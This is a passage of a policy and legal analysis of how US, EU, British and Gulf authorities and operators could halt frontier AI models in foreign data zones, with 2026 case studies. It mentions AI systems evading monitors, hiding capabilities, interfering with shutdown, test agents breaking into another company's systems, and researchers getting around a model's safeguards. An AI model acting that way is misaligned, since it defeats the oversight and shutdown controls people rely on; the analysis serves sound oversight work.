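A "catastrophic risk" under the FRONTIER Act is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Harm does not have to have occurred, so alarming test results could be enough if the Secretary can link them to casualties or damage on that scale.

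The Secretary could suspend "development, deployment, or internal use". Training is plainly part of development in ordinary English, and the bill defines a frontier developer partly as a company that has begun to train a frontier model. But section 8 never uses the phrase "training run", and other parts of the bill list "development" and "training" separately. A developer's lawyers would cite this to argue that the power doesn't cover training. They would probably lose, because a power to suspend development that left out training would cover very little, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "training" to section 8.

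The threshold for a frontier model could cause more trouble, because the bill defines one as a model "that was trained" with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a run that has only just started has not reached that number. Half of the hypothetical zone's 500 MW could power roughly 180,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. If each chip performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, a model trained from scratch on them would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 16 days. Newer chips would take less time. Until the run passes the threshold, the developer could argue that there is no frontier model to suspend. The gap matters less if the run builds on an earlier model, because the bill also counts the computation used to train the original.

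The definition also requires a model to be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer might argue that a half-trained model in its own cluster is not used in commerce. The zone's location would help the government here, because running a model on chips in Saudi Arabia, in a building that a Saudi company may own, looks much like foreign commerce.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment, and can skip advance notice to the developer if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the run suspended, the Secretary must replace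 it before then with a final order, which needs written findings and lasts up to 90 days. No court can set aside the provisional order while it is in force, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer that thinks the Secretary has misread a test result could therefore be offline for six weeks before a judge considers it.

Over a longer period the rules favour the developer. The Commerce Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, must make a new finding that the danger persists for each renewal, and must answer within 14 days any request to lift the order. If the Secretary does nothing, the order lapses and the developer may restart without the Secretary's permission.

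The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes licensed outside verifiers with access to unredacted records at the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, which is a long time if a model is already attacking something. The arrangement is useful for a data zone because the verifier can read the logs at the company's head office, without having to get permission to enter a building in Saudi Arabia.

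The FRONTIER Act could also take powers away, because Section 8 would be the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls or the 1977 emergency act for that purpose, though they could still use them for others, such as keeping a model from foreign nationals. The clause could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was unenforceable whenever the incident behind it was also a continuing catastrophic risk. Congress could fix this by having one bill refer to the other.

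### The AI Kill Switch Act: stopping a model after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act requires a covered incident before a halt order, but the incident can be much less than a catastrophe. Unintended conduct by the model qualifies if it kills 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Three other kinds of incident qualify without any damage: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, the model hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", which covers a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

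The two triggers would give different answers about the hypothetical zone:

- A training run there produces test results suggesting that the finished model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Commerce Secretary might be able to act. The Homeland Security Secretary could not, because nothing has happened outside a test.
- The deployed model hides its actions from the developer's monitors for a week and does no damage. The Homeland Security Secretary could act at once, whereas the Commerce Secretary would have to show that the behaviour pointed to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.
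- The deployed model is shutting down hospitals. Either could act, subject to the exclusivity clause.

The exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" may be too broad. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast noted that this incident began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The government could argue that the test effectively ended when the agents reached someone else's servers, but the bill's text leaves this unclear.

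The Homeland Security Secretary could order "action proportionate" to the incident, which "may include" stopping inference, cutting off users or shutting the system down. All of the listed actions concern a finished system. "May include" leaves some room to argue for a halt to training, but a court would probably expect Congress to authorize such an expensive step more clearly. However, when a developer trains a model by having it attempt tasks, each attempt is inference. An order to stop all inference with a released model would therefore also require the developer to stop further training of that model by this method, but not to stop training a new model from scratch.

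The bill does more than the FRONTIER Act to ensure that a halt order is carried out. It would make companies maintain the technical ability to stop their systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment, and would fine them up to $2 million a day if they did not. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell users what to expect, and confirm that it has complied, which the department must then verify. For a zone in Saudi Arabia, an on-site inspection would need Saudi consent, and the bill allows investigations abroad only where they are "consistent with applicable law". The department could read telemetry from Washington, so verification would not have to wait for access to the site.

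The bill's largest omission is the lack of rules for restarting. It sets no end date for the order, no conditions for lifting it and no duty to reconsider it later. The company can petition within 48 hours, and the department has five days to reply. If it doesn't reply, the petition counts as refused. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Preserving the weights at least keeps a restart possible.

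### The European Union's power over models on its market

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act (2024), the European Commission may request that providers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, comply with their duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that does not meet the request can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission has had this enforcement power since August 2026.

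The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. For a withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", and it normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent health or safety cases. The Act sets no maximum duration for these measures. A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This is the closest thing to a restart procedure in Article 93.

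The power to order a halt mostly does not extend to training. Withdrawal and recall apply only to models on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Commission could perhaps ask for a pause in the further training of a model already on the market, as a way of reducing risk, but its legal basis for doing so would be uncertain.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, often cited as a kill switch requirement, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, so it excludes a frontier model in training. The article also governs only how companies design their systems and gives no official the power to stop one. Perez found binding stopping requirements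 in only seven of forty AI governance instruments, and objects that such provisions rarely specify when a system may be stopped, what counts as a safe state, or who may stop it. The last omission matters most in a data zone.

### The British amendments

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to tighten security rules for essential services. As introduced, it brought large data centres under regulation and let ministers give directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangered national security. Two amendments, new clause 12 in the House of Commons and one from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones in the House of Lords, proposed adding an emergency power over AI. Neither is known to have become law by early December 2026, but amendments that the government has not drafted seldom do, so this is weak evidence of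 whether ministers think they need such a power.

The proposals are still relevant to data zones because they would let Britain give orders to any company that runs a data centre on British territory, whatever the company's nationality and whoever owns the model inside. Any host state could do the same. A similar Saudi statute would supply the domestic power that the draft hub law's clause on Virtual Hubs relies on but does not create.

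In an Extended or Private Hub, the same statute might have much less effect, because the kingdom would have promised to limit its own role inside the hub. A host that wants to keep an emergency power should therefore write it into the zone agreement, so that using it doesn't breach the agreement, and also pass a domestic law, because local officials may otherwise lack the authority to act.

### Company, territory and market

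The two American bills apply to companies, the British proposals to a territory, and Article 93 to a market. Export controls apply to a piece of technology even when it changes owners, and they also restrict what Americans may do with it.

An order that attaches to a company can work abroad without any official going there. The government serves the order on the developer in California, whose managers live and have assets there. The managers tell their engineers to end the jobs in Saudi Arabia, which the engineers do over the network. The United States has compelled only people within its own territory, where its enforcement jurisdiction is not in doubt. American courts have long issued orders that govern conduct abroad. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal court had jurisdiction to grant relief against a Texan who was selling counterfeit Bulova watches in Mexico, reasoning that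 a court may order a person before it to act, or to stop acting, outside its territory. The Court has since narrowed the foreign reach of the trademark statute applied in that case, but courts can still direct a person before them.

Both bills are vulnerable to a separate argument that Congress did not write them to apply abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce was not clear enough. The FRONTIER Act has little more than that, since it covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". The AI Kill Switch Act mentions places outside the United States only when it deals with investigations, so a developer could argue that Congress would have mentioned them again if it had meant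 shutdown orders to apply there.

The government could reasonably reply that courts also ask where the conduct a statute regulates takes place. If managers in California decide to continue the run and engineers there send the commands, an order to stop is a domestic application of the law even though the chips are elsewhere. That argument gets weaker as a company moves decisions and staff to the zone. It would be far safer for Congress to state in the law that an order applies to a covered model wherever it is running.

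The zone agreement cannot extend a statute's reach on behalf of Congress. Even if Saudi Arabia agrees that American law governs the hub, a statute that applies only within the United States will not apply there. Saudi consent can, however, remove objections under international law to applying American rules to non-Americans in the zone, such as a Saudi technician employed by the building's owner. Without that consent, the United States would have a weaker claim to tell the technician what to do.

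For an American developer, then, the zone's special status adds little to the US government's power to order a halt, because the same order would bind the company if its machines were in an ordinary Saudi data centre. The status matters more when the company is foreign to the guest state. If a French developer ran the hub under American law, the FRONTIER Act might cover it because it does business with Americans, but the penalties would depend on how much the developer had to lose in the United States.

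### A halt order in the hypothetical zone

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law and clearly applies abroad, and the Commerce Secretary serves the developer with a provisional order naming the model it is training near Riyadh. The order takes effect immediately and also covers modified versions of that model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. The developer therefore cannot load the last checkpoint at its second training site and continue there, as it could after a Saudi power cut.

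The order also binds the developer's affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended work. The bill oddly defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a Saudi subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The "in concert" wording should cover that subsidiary anyway. It could also cover the Saudi owner of the building if the owner helped keep the run going after learning of the order, though merely continuing to supply electricity may not count as participation.

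Everyone involved would therefore be legally required to stop. The American managers have strong reasons to obey, but the civil fine may not be the main one. At about $3 an hour for each H100, a typical rental price in 2026, the 180,000 training chips would be worth about $13 million a day, more than the $10 million the developer would pay for one continuing violation. The individuals who decide could also face ten years in prison, which, unlike the fine, they cannot pass on to shareholders. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm.

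The threat is much weaker outside the United States. The Saudi building owner may have no American assets. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so a technician who ignored the order would mostly risk legal trouble when travelling. If the developer had given staff in Riyadh sole control of the cluster, the company-based order would work only to the extent that head office could make them comply.

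Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the training half of the zone would probably keep running. An order would cover the half that serves users, and if the Secretary extended it to the whole system, the developer would also have to stop the model on its other servers. The bill binds only the covered company, so nobody could use it against the building's owner. But a developer that had complied with the bill would have a tested way to shut its model down, which the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require.

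The European Commission could have the model withdrawn from the EU, but this would not affect training, and the zone could still serve users elsewhere. Restricting one group of users sometimes stops a model for everyone, as happened in June 2026 when Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. But developers usually know which country a customer is paying from, so withdrawing only from the EU would be easier than separating users by nationality.

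A Saudi statute modelled on the British proposals would stop both halves of the zone, even if the developer refused or had lost control of its own systems. It would not stop the second training site, and using it in an Extended Hub might break the kingdom's agreement with the United States. An order from Washington to the company would cover every site, but the company must be willing and able to act. If someone has stolen the developer's credentials, or the model is interfering with attempts to shut it down, the developer may be unable to carry out the order, and the machines are on Saudi soil. Saudi Arabia might also order the developer to keep running a service that Washington had told it to stop, and neither American bill has a rule for that.

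## What the operator controls and what licences and contracts add

If a developer has lost its credentials, its cloud provider or the owner of the building may still be able to stop the model. Stargate UAE, the first computing cluster on the joint UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi, has the best-documented division of these roles in the Gulf. The campus is not a legal enclave, so the United States has to work through companies, licences and contracts.

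### Three companies that could stop a model at Stargate UAE

The partners announced in May 2025 that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that the UAE effectively controls, would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), G42 reportedly owns and funds the project, and its data-centre subsidiary Khazna probably designed and built the site. Khazna has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 MW and is commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nobody has reported frontier training there yet.

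OpenAI, as the model developer, could stop the work most cleanly. An engineer with the right credentials can save a checkpoint and then cancel the training job in the scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. To halt a deployed model, the company can revoke customers' access or end the processes that answer them. If it keeps the weights encrypted, it can also withdraw the decryption keys. A server without the key cannot load the model, so this mostly prevents a restart. A copy already in a chip's memory keeps running until somebody ends the process. OpenAI is also the only one of the three that could do all this at its other sites.

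Oracle, as the cloud provider, could act without OpenAI's help. A cloud provider can normally suspend a customer's account, disconnect the customer's machines from the network, or switch servers off through their management controllers, which are small separate computers that keep working when the main system stops responding. But a provider manages machines and accounts and may not know which job is the dangerous one, so Oracle might have to shut down the whole cluster to be sure of stopping it.

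Khazna owns the building, so its technicians could cut power to a row of racks or an entire hall by opening the breakers, without a password. Investigators might then lose logs that nobody had copied elsewhere, and any other customer on the same circuit would lose power. Somebody would also have to tell the technicians which racks to shut off.

It is unclear who would employ those technicians. In the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "American companies will operate the data centers". According to Chavez, the UAE owns and operates the facilities while American firms run the AI systems inside, and the details of operational governance are still pending. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick meant that American companies would run the computing rather than the building. The employer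 would matter in an emergency, because technicians at the breakers who worked for an American company would answer to a firm that the US government can give orders to, while Khazna employees would answer to Abu Dhabi.

An operator may also be able to stop the machines without being entitled to. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer that threatens security, but the partners have not published theirs for Stargate UAE. Khazna would probably breach its service commitments if it cut the power on its own initiative. It would have a much better defence if the Emirati government had ordered the cut, and no zone treaty would prevent the government from doing so. The UAE would therefore face fewer legal obstacles to a physical stop than Saudi Arabia would in the hypothetical 500 MW zone.

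*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target. The article cites a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Splitting up the campus would make little difference to an OpenAI engineer cancelling a job over the network, but to halt a job on site, Khazna would have to send people to more buildings, some of them underground.

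### What developers have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company's leadership decides on the advice of an internal safety group. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

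Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a much weaker commitment to delay development if it considers itself the leader of the AI race and the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic could therefore keep training if it thought a competitor was level with it.

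These policies cover a model wherever it trains, including Abu Dhabi, but they give nobody outside the company a right to demand a stop. G42 could not invoke OpenAI's framework against OpenAI unless their contract incorporated it, and neither could the Emirati or American government.

California law gives developers' pause commitments some legal force. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, wherever their chips are, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can rewrite its framework to drop a pause commitment, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, goes somewhat further by committing signatories to proceed with development only if they judge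 the systemic risks acceptable. Under both the law and the code, the developer still makes the first judgement about its own model.

### How Washington can act through the operator

An American halt order backed by statute would bind OpenAI and Oracle in Abu Dhabi. The US government has less direct authority over G42 and Khazna, and with them it has relied mainly on export licences.

The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence. In principle, it could require the recipient to stop computing when told to, though nobody has reported a licence with such a condition. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the civil fine for a violation can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a breach involving $1 billion of chips could cost $2 billion.

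The reported conditions aim instead to keep chips and model weights away from China. In November 2025 Commerce authorized 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A month earlier, Chavez expected licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require logging, auditability and American inspection rights. Those rights could help inspectors verify a halt but would not let them order one.

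The most developed arrangement is an older one between Microsoft and G42. In September 2024 the United States approved chip exports to a facility that Microsoft runs inside a G42 data centre. The two companies had already signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which despite its name is a contract between the companies. It provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, and a joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter. These measures are too slow for an AI emergency. It would help more that Microsoft's own staff operate the cloud there, because Washington can reach Microsoft in an hour.

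The two governments promised a "Regulated Technology Environment" for the new campus. According to the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), it requires approved Emirati organizations that acquire controlled American technology to follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". The statement is about diversion and unauthorized access, so a dangerous model that OpenAI was training on its own chips, with full authorization, could pass every audit it describes.

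G42 is also piloting a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as tracking every workload on a cluster cryptographically and giving American partners a real-time view. If it works as described, officials in Washington could check within minutes whether a job had ended. But the system is voluntary. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official whom the embassy quotes, described it as covering clusters that G42 uses and owns, so it might not cover OpenAI's.

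Washington could also apply pressure by withholding later chip shipments, spare parts, software updates and engineering support. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year into the UAE, about 100,000 of them for G42 and the rest for American firms, according to Chavez. Chips already installed would keep running, though a cluster without support would probably deteriorate over months. Nvidia could not turn them off remotely, since it said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. Withholding supplies could therefore stop a run only by persuading G42 or the Emirati government to halt it before the harm occurs.

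Chavez warns that Gulf money could also pull American AI companies closer to their hosts' priorities. OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI would presumably still obey a binding American order, but it might argue for longer about a non-binding request, particularly if the model was serving Emirati ministries.

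### What the July 2026 rule changed

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, an export category that includes many of America's closest allies. Just Security argues that this move gave away control over computing power, and that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions.

The rule's text is narrower than that. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

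- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but excluding state-owned corporations and government contractors.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep the approval after that they must become American companies or apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

The rule does not name Khazna. It extends approval to the American companies' subsidiaries but has no similar clause for G42's, so a shipment with Khazna as the final recipient might still need a licence. The rule does not name Anthropic either, so Anthropic would have to seek approval or a licence before taking its own advanced chips to Abu Dhabi.

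The rule's main drawback for anyone who wants to halt a model is that it removes a chance to bargain. When a company needs a licence for its next 50,000 chips, Washington can ask it to accept a stop condition first. Washington loses little leverage over OpenAI and Oracle, because American law can bind them directly. It loses the most over the UAE's own agencies, whose approval has no expiry date. If the Emirati military trained a model on these chips with its own staff, Washington would have no licence condition to enforce and no American operator to contact.

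G42 falls between the two. If it does not become a US company by April, Commerce can ask for a halt condition when G42 reapplies. If it does, the US government would gain more authority over it, though *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a reading by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule does not define what counts as becoming a US company. If G42 became a Delaware holding company with all its engineers in Abu Dhabi, the government could easily fine it but would be no better able to stop its training runs or deployments.

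The rule leaves Commerce several ways to intervene. Approval does not override the separate controls on dangerous end uses and end users, and companies may not deal in chips they know were exported illegally. Commerce adopted the rule without advance notice or public comment, and could presumably remove a company from the list just as quickly. It can also issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from receiving controlled American goods and bars others from servicing the ones it has. But such an order requires evidence of an imminent export violation, and a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking an export rule. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would rule out using export controls against imminent catastrophic risk.

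### The Saudi arrangements with HUMAIN

HUMAIN has two large American partnerships that would work very differently in an emergency. The table compares them with the Emirati projects. It is based on Chavez's account of who controls what, and also reflects the licences and the rule that came later.

| Project | Who would run the computing | Host's control | Washington's best route to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
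| Microsoft–G42 (UAE) | Microsoft | Owns the data centre through G42 | An order to Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle | Owns the site through G42 | An order to OpenAI or Oracle |
| AWS–HUMAIN AI Zone (Saudi Arabia) | Amazon runs the cloud; HUMAIN builds and runs Saudi models on it | Ownership of the buildings undisclosed | An order to Amazon |
| Nvidia–HUMAIN AI factories (Saudi Arabia) | HUMAIN | Owns and operates everything | Licence conditions and pressure on supplies |

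In the AI Zone, Amazon could cut off the servers running a Saudi model, though it might have no right to inspect the model or access its weights. The AI factories would have no American operator. If HUMAIN refused to end a training run there, the United States could threaten to withhold future chips and wait for it to comply.

The US government nonetheless has more power over licences in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, because the July rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN still needs permission for its advanced chips, so American officials could ask for a halt clause each time it applies. They would have to ask early, because the promise of future shipments will matter less to HUMAIN as it gets the chips it wants.

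Chavez raises a related problem called drift. An operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building, and ends up with a site that no American official has reviewed as a whole. A halt procedure could become outdated in the same way. If engineers tested it on the original halls and nobody updated it, the newest hall might keep running after everyone believed the site was down.

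Washington could halt work in the hypothetical 500 MW zone more easily than in HUMAIN's factories, because an American developer would run its own machines there. The chips would still need licences under the present rules, so Commerce could require a tested stop procedure before the first shipment, whether or not Saudi Arabia enacts its Hub Law. But the procedure would depend on continued access to the site. Chavez warns that, without a clear legal framework, the host's sovereignty over the physical assets may eventually override American influence.

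### The Pentagon's objection to an operator with a switch

Governments have reason to resist these arrangements, because a ministry that relies on a model does not want a company, especially a foreign one, to be able to turn it off. The Pentagon has made much the same complaint about an American company.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. An internal memorandum warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

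The warning looks wrong on the facts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic only supplies the model and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it once it is in use on Pentagon systems. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and its usage limits are only contractual. The court set aside one of the designations in August.

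The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use old models forever. The majority also read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. It cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as Reuters reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

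Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberate subversion and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA, an industry group, shares some of her concern, arguing in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

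The ruling concerns what the Pentagon may buy, so it does not forbid stop mechanisms in commercial data zones, but it could discourage them. A developer that kept the power to shut down a customer's model would give the Pentagon a better argument for exclusion than it had against Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine developers that could not stop their systems. Congress could reconcile the two by specifying that a shutdown capability required by law is not a supply-chain risk.

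The answer to the Pentagon's complaint is that someone must be able to stop the system, and if the developer can't, only whoever runs the machines can. That is defensible on the Pentagon's own systems, because the military and its contractors can end the process themselves and answer to the US government. But if OpenAI handed its weights to G42 on the same terms, only G42 and the UAE could stop that copy, and an American halt order to OpenAI would have no effect on it.

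The host has the reverse concern. If only OpenAI's engineers in California can end a job cleanly, the UAE must either rely on them to respond or cut the power to everything. It could ask for an on-site team with enough access to stop a job but not to read or copy the weights. That would protect OpenAI's property and give the UAE a less destructive option than cutting the power. An on-site team would not satisfy a government that objects to any outside party being able to interrupt a model it depends on, and the UAE may come to object to OpenAI having that ability as its ministries use more of the company's products.

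## Stops that happened in 2026

In March 2026 a fire department in the UAE cut the power to one of Amazon's data centres, which is the closest known case to a host state halting a foreign company's AI. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide, and in July OpenAI shut down test runs whose agents had broken into another company's systems. None of these stops happened in a legal enclave, and no government ordered a training run to stop. But the three cases show who controlled each of the five steps of a halt, and how long the steps took.

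### The fire at Amazon's data centre

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and US allies in the Gulf. The next afternoon, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre caught fire. AWS at first blamed unspecified "objects". Two days later it confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

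The best record of the power cut is AWS's own status page, which IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces with the time of each update. In UAE time, the sequence was:

- **1 March, about 16:30.** Objects strike the data centre. (Another AWS update puts the loss of power at about 16:00, so at least one of these times is slightly off.)
- **17:19.** AWS reports a power problem at the site.
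- **19:09.** AWS reports that most of its services have shifted their traffic to other sites.
- **21:41.** AWS discloses that the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while fighting the fire. The company is "still awaiting permission" to restore it.
- **2 March, 10:46.** AWS confirms that power has failed at a second group of data centres.
- **18:22.** AWS expects recovery to take at least another day, because it needs repairs, safety checks and "coordination with local authorities".

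The fire department seems to have taken the first three steps itself, deciding on the power cut and carrying it out without needing anyone else's order. It could see that the building was on fire, so it did not have to check AWS's logs or ask the company whether the danger was real. It also shut off the generators, which would otherwise have kept the servers running. The cut probably came within about an hour of the drone strike, though the strike itself may have caused some of the early power loss.

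AWS could verify the stop from its own systems, which showed that the machines were unavailable. But many of the services those machines supported kept running. AWS divides each region into at least three groups of data centres, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Its main storage service in the UAE worked normally while the first group was down and began to fail only when the second group also went down. If a deployed model had been running in all three groups, the fire department's power cut would have reduced its capacity, but the model would have stayed available.

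Local authorities also had to approve the restart. AWS was still waiting for their permission more than five hours after the strike, and it did not say in its later public updates when permission came. By then the damage to the buildings, some of it from the water used to fight the fire, had become a bigger obstacle. At the end of April Amazon expected the recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The incident therefore doesn't show how long the authorities would have kept an undamaged site switched off.

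All press accounts of the power cut, such as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, are based on the same AWS update. No published account gives the fire department's version or names the law it used. Still, AWS was describing its own building and had no obvious reason to invent the detail.

A fire is also the easiest emergency to fit into a zone agreement, since the Luxembourg treaty, consular law and the Saudi draft all allow for one. Saudi firefighters could probably have done the same thing in the hypothetical 500 MW zone. The fire department showed that a local crew can cut all power to an American company's data centre, including from its generators, but only this practical lesson applies to a dangerous model. AWS also wanted the fire out, whereas a developer that thought its model was harmless might refuse to let the crew in, or contest the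 cut while its engineers moved the work elsewhere.

The wait for permission could matter more than the cut itself. After a real fire in the zone, Saudi officials worried about the model could prolong the safety inspection, and the United States would struggle to prove that the delay was a pretext. Luxembourg's duty to keep Estonia's premises in working condition would count against a long delay there. The UAE had made no known treaty promise of that kind.

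The evidence from Bahrain is thinner. AWS lost power at one facility there after the nearby strike, but nobody has reported that the authorities cut it. In early April the interior ministry said that civil defence teams were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack. The Financial Times reported that the damage was to Amazon's cloud operations, according to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). The civil defence response fits the reading that Bahrain kept its ordinary authority over buildings when it passed its data embassy law in 2018, but it does not test that law, because nobody has reported whether the site held data covered by it.

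### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a way its researchers had found to get around the safeguards.

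Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from unnamed sources. Officials spent hours that Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes, until 2:30 p.m., to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written directive came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

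The stop therefore took about nine hours from the phone call but less than five from the letter. Only one side has described the 90-minute deadline, and the two sides were still talking during the afternoon, so the delay has more than one possible explanation. The most likely is that Anthropic would not switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users without a legal order. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers, and OpenAI agreed without an order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But OpenAI had not yet released that model widely, so it had much less to switch off.

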